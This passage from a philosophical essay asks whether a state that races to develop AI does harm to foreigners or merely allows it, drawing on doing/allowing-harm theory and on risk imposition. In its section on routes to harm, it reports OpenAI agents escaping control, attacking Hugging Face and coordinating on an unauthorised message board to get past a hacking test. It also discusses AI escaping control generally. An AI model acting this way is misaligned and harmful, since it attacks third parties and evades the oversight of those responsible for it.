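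Suppose a government must choose between two packages of policies against murder. The milder one includes prison, life sentences and programmes to stop released prisoners from reoffending. The harsher one adds the death penalty. If the figure is right, eighteen more innocent people will be murdered under the milder package for every murderer it spares. Opponents of the death penalty will say that an execution is a killing, whereas a government that chooses the milder package merely fails to prevent some murders. Sunstein and Vermeule replied that a government cannot merely fail to act, because it always has some policy on murder, and keeping an old law is as much a choice as passing a new one.

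They imagined an absolute monarch who defines murder, decides when people may kill in self-defence and fixes the sentences. When her subjects start killing each other, she says she is as free as anyone else not to get involved. Her claim is absurd, because her own rules helped determine how many would die.

Sunstein and Vermeule also argued that even if governments can omit to do things, the good reasons for judging a private person's omissions leniently hardly apply to them. One reason is that people who injure others usually have worse characters than people who fail to help. Another is that a duty to help everyone would leave individuals little freedom to live their own lives. An official whom citizens ask to do something about domestic violence, however, cannot complain that they are interfering with her liberty.

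*Killing in Good Conscience*, an article in the *New Criminal Law Review*, objects that the same logic would justify other state injustices besides executions. If the deaths a government inflicts count the same as those it fails to prevent, the government seems to have a reason to hang an innocent man whenever doing so would deter two murders. The objection matters for AI because the foreigners whom racing endangers are innocent, unlike most people on death row.

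Sunstein and Vermeule did not discuss AI, but the argument about packages is easy to extend to it. They remarked that pacifists are right that wars kill civilians, but that refusing to fight often leads to civilian deaths too. Similarly, state A must have some policy on AI, and people may die whether the policy is fast or slow.

The monarch example is harder to extend in the way a supporter of racing would like. The monarch cannot call herself a bystander because the killers live under rules that she made. State A makes the rules for its own AI companies but not for its rival, B. So A is in much the same position as the monarch if one of its companies releases a system that kills people abroad, but not if A holds back and B attacks A's citizens. Anyone who finds the monarch example convincing therefore has a reason to accept premise 1, that racing does harm, but the example gives them no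 reason to reject premise 2, that restraint only allows harm.

### Intended and foreseen deaths

Critics have attacked the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm in the same way. In *Intending, Foreseeing and the State* (2007), the philosopher David Enoch argued that, whether or not the distinction matters in general, there are additional reasons to doubt that it matters for states. This view is attractive because weighing side effects is a large part of a government's job. A government that floods a valley to build a dam can hardly say that the foreseen side effects are none of its business, as a private person sometimes can.

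Sunstein and Vermeule had similar doubts about the claim, made by critics of the death penalty, that a government that executes people intends to kill and one with milder laws does not. A law emerges from bargaining among voters, legislators, officials and judges, who may all want different things, so it is unclear what it would mean for the government to intend anything. A lack of intention also seems to excuse little. If regulators reject a car-safety rule that would save many lives, few people will accept the regulators' defence that they did not want anyone to die.

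If this is right, A cannot excuse deaths abroad by saying that it never wanted them. It would also be a problem for Lazar, whose argument for killing innocent people to protect one's own covers only deaths that the killers foresee but do not intend. But it does not affect the distinction between doing and allowing harm, since a state can do harm without intending it.

### Having to act and doing harm

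In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein agreed that a state has to act to respect people's rights. But he thought Holmes and Sunstein had refuted the distinction lawyers usually draw, between acts and omissions, when the one that matters is the distinction philosophers draw between doing harm and allowing it. Sometimes a person must act to avoid doing harm. If a driver has accidentally mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian, he has to turn the wheel. If he sits still and hits her, he has killed her, not merely failed to save her, even if turning would have wrecked the car he was driving to rescue two other people.

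A state that jails an innocent woman harms her, while a state that fails to catch a burglar only allows harm to his victims, even if both failures would have been equally expensive to prevent. The distinction gives the state a reason to spend more on preventing wrongful imprisonment.

The example of the car suits AI well, though Hosein did not apply it that way. If a government laboratory has started a dangerous system, switching it off requires action, but a government that leaves it running cannot claim that it merely allowed the harm. Similarly, restraint does not count as doing harm just because it requires a large staff of inspectors.

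Hosein answered Sunstein and Vermeule with another case about a driver. She is hurrying to save five people from drowning when she finds a man with a broken leg lying in the road, and she can get past only by running him over. Most people think she must stop. If she does, the five people she could have saved drown, but she has not killed them. Hosein thought the same would be true if she were a police officer or a firefighter on duty. That more people die under the milder package therefore does not show that the government kills them. The government acts under both packages, but it puts people to death only under the harsher one.

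This answers the claim that the distinction makes no sense for governments. It works less well against the example of the monarch, since the driver did not make the rules that put five people in the water. On this point, Hosein argued that responsibility would spread very widely if influence were enough to create it. A higher cigarette tax leads some people to change jobs or move to another city, where a few of them will be murdered by someone they would otherwise never have met. Churches, banks and sports clubs have similar effects, and nobody holds them responsible for murder. People share the blame for someone else's crime only if they contribute in particular ways, such as encouraging the criminal or deliberately supplying the means. Sudan's government was responsible for killings in Darfur because it armed the Janjaweed militia so that the militia could carry out raids. Hosein saw no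 reason to judge states by different rules.

Sunstein and Vermeule could still say that a state, unlike a passing stranger, has a duty to protect its citizens, and that this makes failing them as bad as harming them. Hosein answered with a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. A father in Oklahoma poisoned his eight-year-old son with Halloween candy to collect the insurance. Suppose the boy's mother had no part in the poisoning but withheld an antidote because she had insured him too. Both parents had a special duty to the boy and both deserve a murder conviction, but the father still seems worse. A duty to protect someone is also an extra reason not to harm that person. A bodyguard fails in her duty whether she lets a stranger punch her employer or punches him herself. The state's duties to its citizens therefore strengthen the case against harming them as well as the case for helping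 them. The state may owe foreigners no such protection, so for them Hosein needed his separate principle that special duties cannot override other people's rights.

### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man seized a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and eventually landed and surrendered. The German parliament passed a law in 2005 with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. It let the defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack. Six people who said they often flew challenged the law.

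The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the law void. One ground was that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in emergencies of this kind, which had little to do with the ethics of killing. The other was that the law let the state kill innocent passengers and crew, which violated their right to life and their human dignity.

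The Court agreed that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, and that in special cases there may be only one effective way to fulfil it. But it held that the state may use only means compatible with the constitution. The passengers also have a right to protection, and a state that shot them down would be attacking them as well as denying them that protection. This is very close to the philosophers' contrast between doing and allowing harm.

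The Court also called the idea that passengers consent to their deaths by boarding a plane an "entirely preposterous fiction". It rejected the argument that they would soon die anyway, because a person's right to life does not depend on how long she has left, and because officials on the ground could seldom be sure that everyone on board would die. It had no objection in principle to shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, since they had created the danger and could end it by giving up.

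On Sunstein and Vermeule's view, a government that lets the plane hit a crowded stadium has simply chosen the option with more deaths. The judgment is evidence that a legal system can coherently apply the distinction to the state, though one court's reading of one constitution cannot show that the distinction is morally sound. The Court relied on dignity, saying that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects and killing them as a means of saving others. A philosopher might dispute this, because the passengers' presence is of no use to the air force. The simpler explanation of why shooting would be wrong is that the state would be killing people who have done nothing to deserve it.

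In an AI race, people in countries that build no advanced AI are in the position of the passengers. But a pilot who fires on an airliner is almost certain to kill everyone on board, whereas racing may kill nobody. The Court was also concerned with peacetime. It left open whether people might have to give up their lives to repel an attack aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, because the law it was reviewing concerned hijackings, which do not have that aim. Amodei fears that authoritarian states could use AI to dominate democracies by force, which is closer to the case the Court left open.

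### When companies do the racing

Even if states can do harm, it is often unclear whether the state did a particular harm, as Hosein admitted. AI is a difficult case because private companies build most of the leading systems. A government may say that its companies are racing and that it has merely not stopped them. Johnson came close to this position when he ruled out a moratorium but said that companies could choose to slow down.

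Writers on refugees have dealt with a similar defence. Most describe Western states as bystanders who ought to rescue refugees if they can do so without much sacrifice. Hillier-Smith (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Refugees*, looked instead at what those states were doing. Under an arrangement between EU states and Libya, people trying to reach Europe ended up in detention centres on the Libyan coast that EU states helped to fund. Many suffered hunger, rape and torture there. Someone who pushes a stranger in front of a train does harm to him, even though somebody else set the train in motion. The same reasoning counts against the defence that EU states only put people into conditions they had not created.

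Hillier-Smith argued that European states also do harm when they close the routes out of dangerous places. Suppose a woman on a railway line could easily step out of the way of a train, but someone ties her to the track. He has killed her, and he would also have killed her if he had put up a barrier she could not get past. This comparison is less convincing than the one about detention, because the refugees' escape route leads into the territory of the states that close it. A householder who locks his door against a woman fleeing an attacker behaves badly, but he has a better claim to control his door than anyone has to control a stranger's way off a railway line.

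The philosopher Serena Parekh described the long confinement of refugees in camps as a structural injustice, which many agents bring about unintentionally while each pursues acceptable ends. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma think along similar lines. Hillier-Smith picked out particular policies and asked what each of them does to people, and one can ask the same about a government's AI policies.

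If A's government builds an AI system in its own laboratory, it cannot blame the companies. Its officials act on its behalf, as an executioner does, and any harm they do in that role is the state's doing. Using a contractor makes little difference. Sunstein and Vermeule questioned whether it matters much if an executioner is a volunteer rather than on the government's payroll, and the same doubt applies to a company that builds a military system to a government's specification.

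A government that only buys from AI companies or subsidises them is harder to judge. It is like a customer of the delivery firm whose drivers skip the morning brake check. A customer who sends a parcel with the firm does not run anyone over. But if she offers a bonus for every parcel that arrives before eight, knowing that the drivers can earn it only by skipping the check, she encourages the practice that makes the vans dangerous. By Hosein's standard, she shares responsibility for the accidents.

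Subsidies can be of either kind. A government that pays for computer science degrees helps AI companies, but careful companies benefit from the graduates as much as careless ones. A government that offers cheap computing power only to companies that promise to release their next model before B's companies do is paying them to hurry. Unlike Sudan's government, which wanted the raids, it does not want an accident, but it does want the companies to hurry, which makes an accident more likely. Still, helping someone to do harm may not be quite as bad as doing it oneself. Hosein noted that accomplices seem to receive shorter sentences than the main offenders. A government that accepts this could give more weight to deaths to which its subsidies contributed than to deaths it merely allowed, but less than the full weight w.

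Hosein also claimed that a state does not authorise an action merely by failing to prohibit or prevent it, especially when it holds back out of respect for people's rights. He supports this mainly with his remarks about accomplices and the example of seat belts. More people will die if a state does not require seat belts, but it is less responsible for those deaths than if it had killed the people itself, in part because they could have chosen to wear one. The example gives weaker support in the case of AI, because drivers who leave off their seat belts mostly endanger themselves, whereas people abroad have no say in how careful A's companies are. And a government that leaves its companies alone in order to beat B is not doing so out of respect for their rights. Even so, a state does not authorise an action just because it has a bad motive for not prohibiting it. If A only fails to pass a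 law, it allows what its companies do, and premise 1 is not true of it. It is doubtful whether such a state is racing at all, since racing requires it to act.

Sunstein and Vermeule would say that the law is never silent. If a homeowner sues a factory over its smoke and loses, the court has in effect given the factory a right to pollute. They are right about this case, because the law now protects the factory as well as tolerating its smoke, and the police will stop the homeowner if she tries to block the chimney. But a government that has never sided with a company against anyone has not given it this kind of protection.

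When a state removes a barrier to harm, whether it does or allows the harm can depend on who provided the barrier. Suppose a province requires outside safety tests for AI systems, and the national parliament then forbids provinces to regulate AI. This removes a barrier that might have stopped a dangerous system, as would repealing a national testing law, but here the barrier was the province's and not parliament's own. McMahan, whose view Hillier-Smith explained and largely accepted, holds that removing a safety net counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and only if it needs that person's continued support or is not yet working. A doctor who takes a patient off a respirator to save five others lets him die. But if a man jumps from a burning building and his enemy drags away the net that a firefighter had placed below, the enemy kills him.

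A national testing law is like the respirator, because the national government provided it and must keep paying for inspectors. A provincial law is more like the firefighter's net, because the province put it in place and was willing to maintain it. On McMahan's view, a national government that strikes down the provincial law does harm if people die as a result, and Hosein's point about failing to prohibit cannot excuse it, because the government has prohibited the tests.

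The government could reply that a province is part of the state, so the safeguard it removed was its own. This is plausible in a centralised country, where provinces carry out national policy, but much less so in a federation, where provinces have their own lawmaking powers. The government could also reply that the provincial law would have stopped nothing, perhaps because no AI company does business there. And if it replaces the provincial tests with equally strict national ones, it has only substituted one safeguard for another.

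## Whether accelerating AI development does harm to foreigners

A government that only leaves its AI companies alone may merely allow the harm they do. But even if state A does more, by building systems in its own laboratories or paying its companies to develop AI faster, that does not establish premise 1, that racing does harm to foreigners. The harm could reach them in three ways, two of which require someone outside A to make a choice first.

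### Three routes to harm abroad

The three routes can be called *escape*, *provocation* and *misuse*. In escape, one of A's systems fails or gets out of control and kills people in other countries. In provocation, A's speed frightens its rival, B, into cutting short B's safety work, and one of B's systems kills people outside A. In misuse, a terrorist group or other third party gets hold of a system A built and uses it to kill people outside A.

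The evidence for escape is the most direct. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini 2026) reports that OpenAI's escaped agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking test. So AI systems can already attack outsiders without being told to. But the target was a company's computers, and the incident does not show that a more patient developer would have prevented it.

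Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing makes AI systems more likely to escape human control. A race leaves less time to learn how to make these systems do what their developers intend, and it draws money and people away from that work. It also makes rivals more secretive and less willing to cooperate on safety. The paper infers these effects from incentives and does not measure them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they also present a reply from its supporters. Researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control them, in which case slowing down would slow safety research too.

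The evidence for provocation is more indirect. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to build AI far more capable than people, but they think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. The best sign that fear of a rival makes governments less cautious comes from the United States, where Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because he thought it would give China the lead. Chinese officials may well reason the same way about the United States. But his remark doesn't show how much safety work a country drops when its rival speeds up. And since B refuses to hold back whatever A does, A can be responsible only for the extra carelessness that its own speed causes in B.

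Provocation could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state may attack a rival it thinks is about to gain the power to dominate it. The deaths would again depend on B's decision to attack.

Misuse has the least evidence behind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a group or individual who gained control of a powerful enough system could use it to dominate everyone else, and Rendall and colleagues mention fears that AI will help people invent biological weapons. Both papers treat misuse as a risk without describing a case of it. Not all safety work would reduce that risk. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a terrorist who uses it wants, so a state could make escape much less likely without making misuse any harder.

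### Four tests of doing harm

Philosophers have proposed several tests for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. None of the four below addresses arms races, so applying them to A takes some interpretation.

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to a death. An agent does harm if she starts the sequence or keeps it going. She allows harm if she only fails to stop the sequence, or removes something that would have stopped it. Foot thought the difference mattered for the usual reason, that people have a stronger claim not to be interfered with than to be helped. In one of her examples, which closely resembles escape, a manufacturer may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that will save many, even if the poisoning is only a side effect.

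Foot made an exception for dangers that are already under way. She thought that nobody may start a flood to put out a fire, but that someone may divert a flood towards a place where fewer people will drown. Racing is more like starting a flood, because an attack by B and an accident with A's system are separate dangers, though a supporter of racing might say that A is only diverting a danger from its own citizens to people abroad. Even a real diversion would be hard to defend when the stakes are similar, as in the earlier case of the two border towns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the philosopher Frances Kamm also thought it clear that a bystander must not turn a runaway trolley from five people onto five others.

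Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, examined Foot's view and proposed a different test. In one of his cases, a man who normally refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has only let him die, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when the man left. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* defends Foot by arguing that the sequence leading to the harm need not start before the agent acts, as long as it is independent of her in the right way. The paper admits that this "right way" still needs explaining. An explanation matters for provocation, because B's carelessness is B's own, but B would be less careless without A.

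Quinn asked whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. Suppose a rescue worker drives past a man trapped in the path of a boulder because she has two injured people in the car. Her driving helps explain the man's death, but only by explaining why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is therefore that failure, and she allows his death. If she instead pushes the boulder at him to clear the road, her most direct contribution is the push, and she kills him.

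Quinn thought that an object's movement can count as an agent's own action. In one case, a man is riding a train to rescue five people when he sees someone on the track. He could stop the train by pulling the cord, but he lets it run on because he wants to reach the five. Quinn thought that the man kills the person on the track, even though he does not move, because the train's movement serves his purpose.

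Quinn argued that doing harm deserves extra weight because people's bodies belong to them. If others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his own body, and it is in effect common property. The argument applies to people in countries that build no advanced AI. Without that extra weight, A would be free to risk their lives whenever its own citizens had more to gain. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that the argument does not single out a right against being harmed, because ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half would give people a say over their bodies equally well.

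Jonathan Bennett proposed counting the agent's options. Someone who pours salt on a slug is *positively relevant* to its death, because most of the other things he could have done would have left it alive. If he fails to move a slug out of the way of a car, he is only *negatively relevant*, because it would also have died if he had read a book or gone for a walk. The test goes wrong in odd cases. Suppose a speck of dust will settle and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save Bill, so Henry is positively relevant to Bill's death if he sits still, though most people would say that he only allows it.

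Bennett's test also has different moral implications from the others. He thought killing seems worse than letting die because harm that people could avoid in many ways is usually easy to avoid. When both are equally hard to avoid, he saw no moral difference between them. So a critic of racing may use Bennett's test to show that A is positively relevant to deaths abroad, but the test does not justify any extra weight w.

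In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard imagines that Bob has a snakebite and must get to hospital. If he pushes a boulder out of his way and it rolls into Victor and crushes him, a chain of events connects Bob's push to Victor's death. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob does not park his car in front of it, his only connection with the death is that his car was not in the boulder's path. Woollard calls facts that can form links in such a chain *substantial*. A fact is substantial if it is positive, such as that the boulder rolled, or if it is contrary to what everybody takes for granted. An agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects her behaviour to the harm. She merely allows harm if her only connection with it is a non-substantial fact about her own body or belongings.

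This gives Woollard an answer to Howard-Snyder's objection. Doing harm interferes with what belongs to another person, while a ban on allowing harm would require people to use their own bodies or possessions for others. If people's bodies are to be truly theirs, they need protection from both, so morality must forbid doing harm and leave people some freedom to allow it.

### Where the tests disagree

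| Test | Escape | Provocation | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot: did A start or sustain the fatal sequence? | Yes | Probably not, because B starts it | Probably not, because the attacker starts it |
| Quinn: was A's most direct contribution an action? | Yes | Yes, if one takes the test literally | Yes if A handed the system over, unclear if someone stole it |
| Bennett: would most of A's other options have avoided the harm? | Yes | Yes, if B would otherwise have taken more care | Yes, if the attacker had no other source |
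| Woollard: does an unbroken chain of substantial facts run from A to the victims? | Yes | Only if B's decision can be a link in it | Only if the attacker's decision can be a link in it |

Suppose that A's laboratory cuts short its tests and switches on a system that spreads to a foreign hospital and shuts down the ventilators. A started the sequence by acting, and each step is a positive fact: the laboratory ran the system, the system copied itself, and the ventilators stopped. Bennett's test counts the ways a person could have moved her body, so applying it to a government means counting policies instead. A then counts as doing harm, because almost anything else it might have done with the money would have avoided the deaths. If A's government only stands by while its companies race, the test classes it as allowing the harm, because the companies would also have raced if it had mended roads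 or raised pensions. Bennett's test also gives awkward results when someone else would have done the same harm anyway, as A may claim B would have.

The tests disagree about provocation because two of them, Quinn's and Bennett's, concern only what A did, which was to speed up, and take no account of B. Suppose that a woman applies for a promotion and gets it, and a jealous colleague goes home and beats his wife. The application is the woman's most direct contribution to the beating, and almost anything else she could have done that day would have prevented it. By both tests, then, she harmed her colleague's wife, but nobody would say that she did. Anyone who uses either test therefore needs a further principle about other people's choices.

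On Foot's test, the colleague starts the violent sequence, and B does the same when its engineers skip their checks. Woollard's test is harder to apply because the difference between positive and negative facts does not settle whether a decision by B's officials can link A's announcement to the skipped checks. The announcement, the officials' alarm and their order to skip the checks are all positive facts, so the chain looks complete. But A does not move the officials as Bob moves the boulder, since they consider the news and decide how to respond.

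Misuse is harder to classify when the dangerous system is stolen. If A's laboratory builds the system and leaves it unguarded, A has both acted and failed to act, and it is not obvious which explains the deaths more directly. Building the system explains why there was something to steal, and the lack of guards explains how the thief got it. Like Bob's missing car, the missing guards are a negative fact about the owner's property. On Woollard's test, they are still a substantial fact if people take it for granted that laboratories guard dangerous AI, as they do with smallpox samples. In that case, A cannot cite the missing guards to show that it only allowed the deaths.

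### When someone else makes the choice

When a second person freely chooses to do harm, the harm is normally that person's doing, even if the first could have prevented it by acting differently. Sir Thomas More refused to support Henry VIII's divorce from Catherine of Aragon, knowing that his refusal would probably leave his wife a widow, but it would be absurd to say that More, and not the king, took her husband from her. If foreseeing someone else's wrong were enough to make it one's own act, police who refused to pay a ransom would be killers whenever a kidnapper carried out his threat to shoot the hostage.

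A person can be responsible for a harm even when someone else freely chooses to carry it out. As Foot remarked, having someone killed is not strictly killing him, but it seems morally just the same. A woman who hires an assassin cannot excuse herself by saying that he was free to refuse. It also matters how free the second person was. If a doctor labels a bottle of poison as medicine and a nurse gives it to a patient, the doctor is the killer because the nurse did not know what she was choosing. Similarly, if A sells a system abroad while hiding a fault it has found, the resulting deaths are still A's doing, even though the buyer chose to switch the system on.

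In cases of provocation, A has not hired B to be careless, and would much prefer B to be careful or, better still, to stop. B's officials also know what they are doing when they skip their tests, and they have turned down a treaty that would have let both countries slow down. These facts make the harm look like B's doing.

But A cannot rely too heavily on B's freedom to choose. A says it has no real choice but to race, because falling behind would leave its people at a rival's mercy. If so, A's speed puts B in the same position. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials who dread losing might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. A supporter of racing who would excuse A for taking such a risk out of fear can hardly put all the blame on B for doing the same. The treaty does not completely resolve this problem, since B might see a treaty that froze A's lead as accepting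 defeat.

The case resembles two drivers who speed up on a busy street to stop each other getting ahead, until one of them hits a pedestrian. Most people would hold the other driver partly responsible, because he helped to create the contest and knew that pedestrians were about. They would be less inclined to blame him if the first driver would have driven just as recklessly without a rival. A's share of responsibility for deaths from provocation therefore depends on how much its speed changes what B does. A generally does more than allow these deaths, because its action puts pressure on B, but it does not do the harm as plainly as a state whose own system kills people.

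When others misuse A's AI, A has supplied the means, and what matters is whom A supplied and what it knew. A shop that sells kitchen knives does not stab anyone, even though the owner knows that a few of its thousands of customers will. If the owner sells a knife to a man who is shouting that he will kill his brother, the shop has helped him do it. Selling a general-purpose AI system to hospitals and banks is more like an ordinary knife sale. Giving a militia a system for raids is like selling the knife to the shouting man, and Hosein's example of Sudan arming the Janjaweed applies directly to that case.

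A state might let anyone download an AI system that it knows could help people make biological weapons. It does not know who will misuse the system, but it has good reason to think that somebody will. This is worse than selling kitchen knives, because one user could do far more damage and because the state could have tested the system for this danger first. It is still not the same as releasing the germs, because the state has made it easier for other people to kill but has not killed anyone itself.

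Theft would normally leave A with the least responsibility. If a spy defeats good defences, A has only failed to prevent the theft. But racing makes it more likely that a theft succeeds because the laboratory postponed security work to save a few months. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008) discusses Foot's example of an actor who spoils a play by failing to turn up. Everyone else's arrangements depended on him, so his absence itself starts the short sequence that ruins it, and he does more than allow the play to be spoiled. If other countries depend on A to guard what it builds, because nobody else can, then A's neglect is closer to the actor's absence than to a stranger's failure to help.

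### An AI system as the one who chooses

The hospital example treated A's system as a link in a causal chain, like a boulder, but AI systems can do things nobody told them to do, as when the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. If B's choices can reduce A's responsibility, perhaps the choices of A's own AI can too, in which case the AI's escape would be a less clear case of A doing harm.

Whether AI systems, rather than the state that developed them, can be the ones doing harm depends partly on whether they are agents. Woollard discusses a paper in which Talbot and colleagues place autonomous machines closer to earthquakes than to people. They argue that an agent must act for reasons, which requires beliefs or desires, which in turn require consciousness, and that machines will lack consciousness for the near future at least. If they are right, the state cannot shift responsibility to its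 AI systems, just as someone who sets off an avalanche cannot blame the snow.

Christian List, whom Woollard also discusses, holds that a machine can have beliefs and desires if it functions in the right way, and could in principle be morally responsible, much as a corporation can. This strengthens the objection but does not establish it, because the woman who hires an assassin also acts through a responsible agent. A's system also differs from B's officials because A's developers gave it whatever aims it has by training it, while the officials had their own aims before A did anything.

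The developers could reply that they never chose those aims. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a system for what it does, but why it does it remains largely unknown, so the system may behave quite differently outside the laboratory. This is a good reason to believe that A did not intend the harm, but a poor reason to think that A did not do it. A breeder who doesn't know how his dogs will treat strangers, and lets them loose near a school because a rival breeder is about to win a prize, cannot blame the dogs' characters for the harm they do.

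It also matters why doing harm is banned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's point that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can. If the ban exists for the victim's sake, it should apply to harm by machines. If it exists because each of us has a special relation to what we ourselves do, it may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. Even then, state A would have little excuse, because its officials are people who must answer for their own decisions.

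Woollard supports the victim's side with the case of a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road. A pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, as a human driver would have to, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would do harm. The pedestrian keeps her protection even though the car has no driver.

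The car's owner or maker does not necessarily do whatever the car does. Quinn's train example offers one way to connect them, since he thought that a person acts through an object if he controls it and intends its harmful movement. An escaped AI system meets neither condition, because A no longer controls it and never intended it to hurt anyone.

Woollard doubts that the two conditions are the right ones. Suppose a log is rolling towards a woman's enemy, and she could easily stop it with a stone but leaves it alone because she wants him hurt. She has control and intends the harm, but she only allows it. But if her car skids into a pedestrian because she is too frightened to turn the wheel, she does harm without intending it, like Hosein's driver on the pavement. People treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

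An escaped system is more like the skidding car than the train, but nobody sits inside it. Woollard thinks existing ideas may not settle who, if anyone, counts as doing what an autonomous machine does, and that societies may have to adopt conventions to decide this. She doesn't find this suspect, since the rule that drivers do what their cars do may itself have begun as a convention. But some conventions would be better than others, and she rejects the idea that the ban on doing harm should not apply to driverless cars. A convention under which nobody does the harm that AI systems do would be very convenient for states that race and leave the people they endanger with no protection against that harm.

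The philosopher Sven Nyholm has suggested that people remain responsible for machines that they supervise and can switch off. A is still responsible for a system that escapes, even though A can no longer switch it off, because A could have switched it off earlier or never switched it on. Similarly, a man who lights a fire on a windy day is not excused when it spreads beyond his control, and the wind makes his decision to light it worse.

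If A's own laboratory rushes out a system that then kills people abroad, A does harm. All four tests give this result, and the system's autonomy does not change it. If A's government only pays a company to hurry, it contributes to the harm, like the customer who offers a bonus for early delivery of parcels. In both cases, the harm is only probable when A decides to race, which raises a separate difficulty.

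A's responsibility also continues after it releases a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone poisoned a teapot that morning and could still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Nathan Hanna argued that keeping quiet would be neither killing nor merely letting die. The poisoner must warn her victim even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. This would not be true if he were just another person in danger. But she may not run over an innocent person on the way to warn him. If A discovers that a system it released is dangerous, A is in the poisoner's position. A has a stronger duty to shut the system down than to rescue foreigners from a danger it did not create, even if the shutdown would give B a few months' advantage.

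### Weighing the three routes separately

The weight given to expected deaths abroad, F, should depend on how those deaths come about. The earlier comparison between racing and restraint gave them all the same weight, w. Let E be the expected deaths from escape, P those from provocation and M those from misuse, so that F = E + P + M. Deaths from escape get the full weight w if A builds the system itself. Deaths from provocation get a smaller weight v, between 1 and w, because A contributes to them through B's choice. Deaths from misuse get a weight of 1 if A merely failed to stop a skilled thief, and more if it supplied the attacker or neglected its defences. If the weight for misuse is 1, a government that gives its citizens' lives no extra weight should hold back when wE + vP + M is greater than C, the expected deaths at home from restraint.

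Suppose, as before, that racing leads to one million expected deaths abroad, restraint leads to one and a half million at home, and w is 2. Let v be 1.5. If 600,000 of the deaths abroad come from escape, 250,000 from provocation and 150,000 from misuse, their weighted total is 1,725,000, and A should hold back. If 200,000 come from escape, 300,000 from provocation and 500,000 from misuse, the total is 1,350,000, and A should race. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case against racing is strongest when the main danger is that A will lose control of its own systems. If A has more to fear from thieves and terrorists misusing those systems, it has less reason to think that it would be doing harm by racing.

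## Whether imposing a risk counts as doing harm

In the earlier example, A's decision to race adds a 1% chance that 100 million foreigners die, which leaves a 99% chance that it adds no deaths. The comparison of wF with C used the expected number of added deaths, one million, and gave them the extra weight that applies to doing harm. A supporter of racing may ask why they deserve that weight, since a state that takes a risk seems to have harmed nobody if the deaths never happen.

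Causing a harm that was unlikely still counts as doing harm, not allowing it. If A's laboratory releases a system with a 1% chance of killing people, and the system does kill people, A has done harm. It is harder to say what A does to foreigners by imposing that risk on them, and whether A wrongs them if the system never harms them.

### Roulette with a sleeping housemate

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, imagines a woman who plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate and never does it again. The gun does not fire. Almost everyone thinks the shooter did something seriously wrong, even if the housemate never finds out. Perhaps she harmed her housemate just by endangering her, or perhaps she wronged her without harming her. A few philosophers think the housemate only had a right not to be shot, which the shooter did not violate.

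The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that imposing a risk can itself be a harm, because it can set back a person's interest in running her own life even if she comes to no physical harm. He compares it to laying a trap, which takes away the option of stepping safely in that spot whether or not anyone ever steps there. He accepts that some risks take away nothing that matters, as when the trap is in a remote forest and the person lives in a city.

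A review in Jotwell (2013), an online journal of legal scholarship, objected that risk limits people's options only metaphorically. Bowen adds that the housemate was asleep and had no choices to lose. A baby cannot run her own life yet, so on Oberdiek's account roulette would not harm her, though it would be just as wrong. Bowen also rejects the idea that risk harms people by frustrating their wish to be safe, since people mostly want to be safe so that they don't get hurt. A man who wants snow so that he can ski gains nothing from it if he never skis. Likewise, someone who wants safety so that she won't get hurt loses nothing from being put at risk if she isn't hurt.

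The trap is a poor model of the danger from AI. If there is a small chance that A's system escapes, a farmer in another country still has all the options she had before, but each is slightly more dangerous. If A treats risk as a harm, it could also count the same deaths twice, once as expected deaths and again as the harm of being exposed to the risk of death.

In *Imposing Risks*, Judith Jarvis Thomson saw the appeal of a right against risk but denied that people have one. In one of her cases, a woman turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that the woman ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. If people have a right against harm but none against risk, a race that ends safely violates nobody's right.

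This is hard to accept in the roulette case. If the housemate had woken up, she would have been justified in fighting the shooter off, even though the chamber might have been empty. A must also decide whether to race before it knows how the race will end. According to another review in Jotwell, Oberdiek criticised Thomson for relying on facts that only come out afterwards. He would judge a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, including what she would have found by investigating with reasonable care. A government therefore cannot make racing more acceptable by declining to test its systems.

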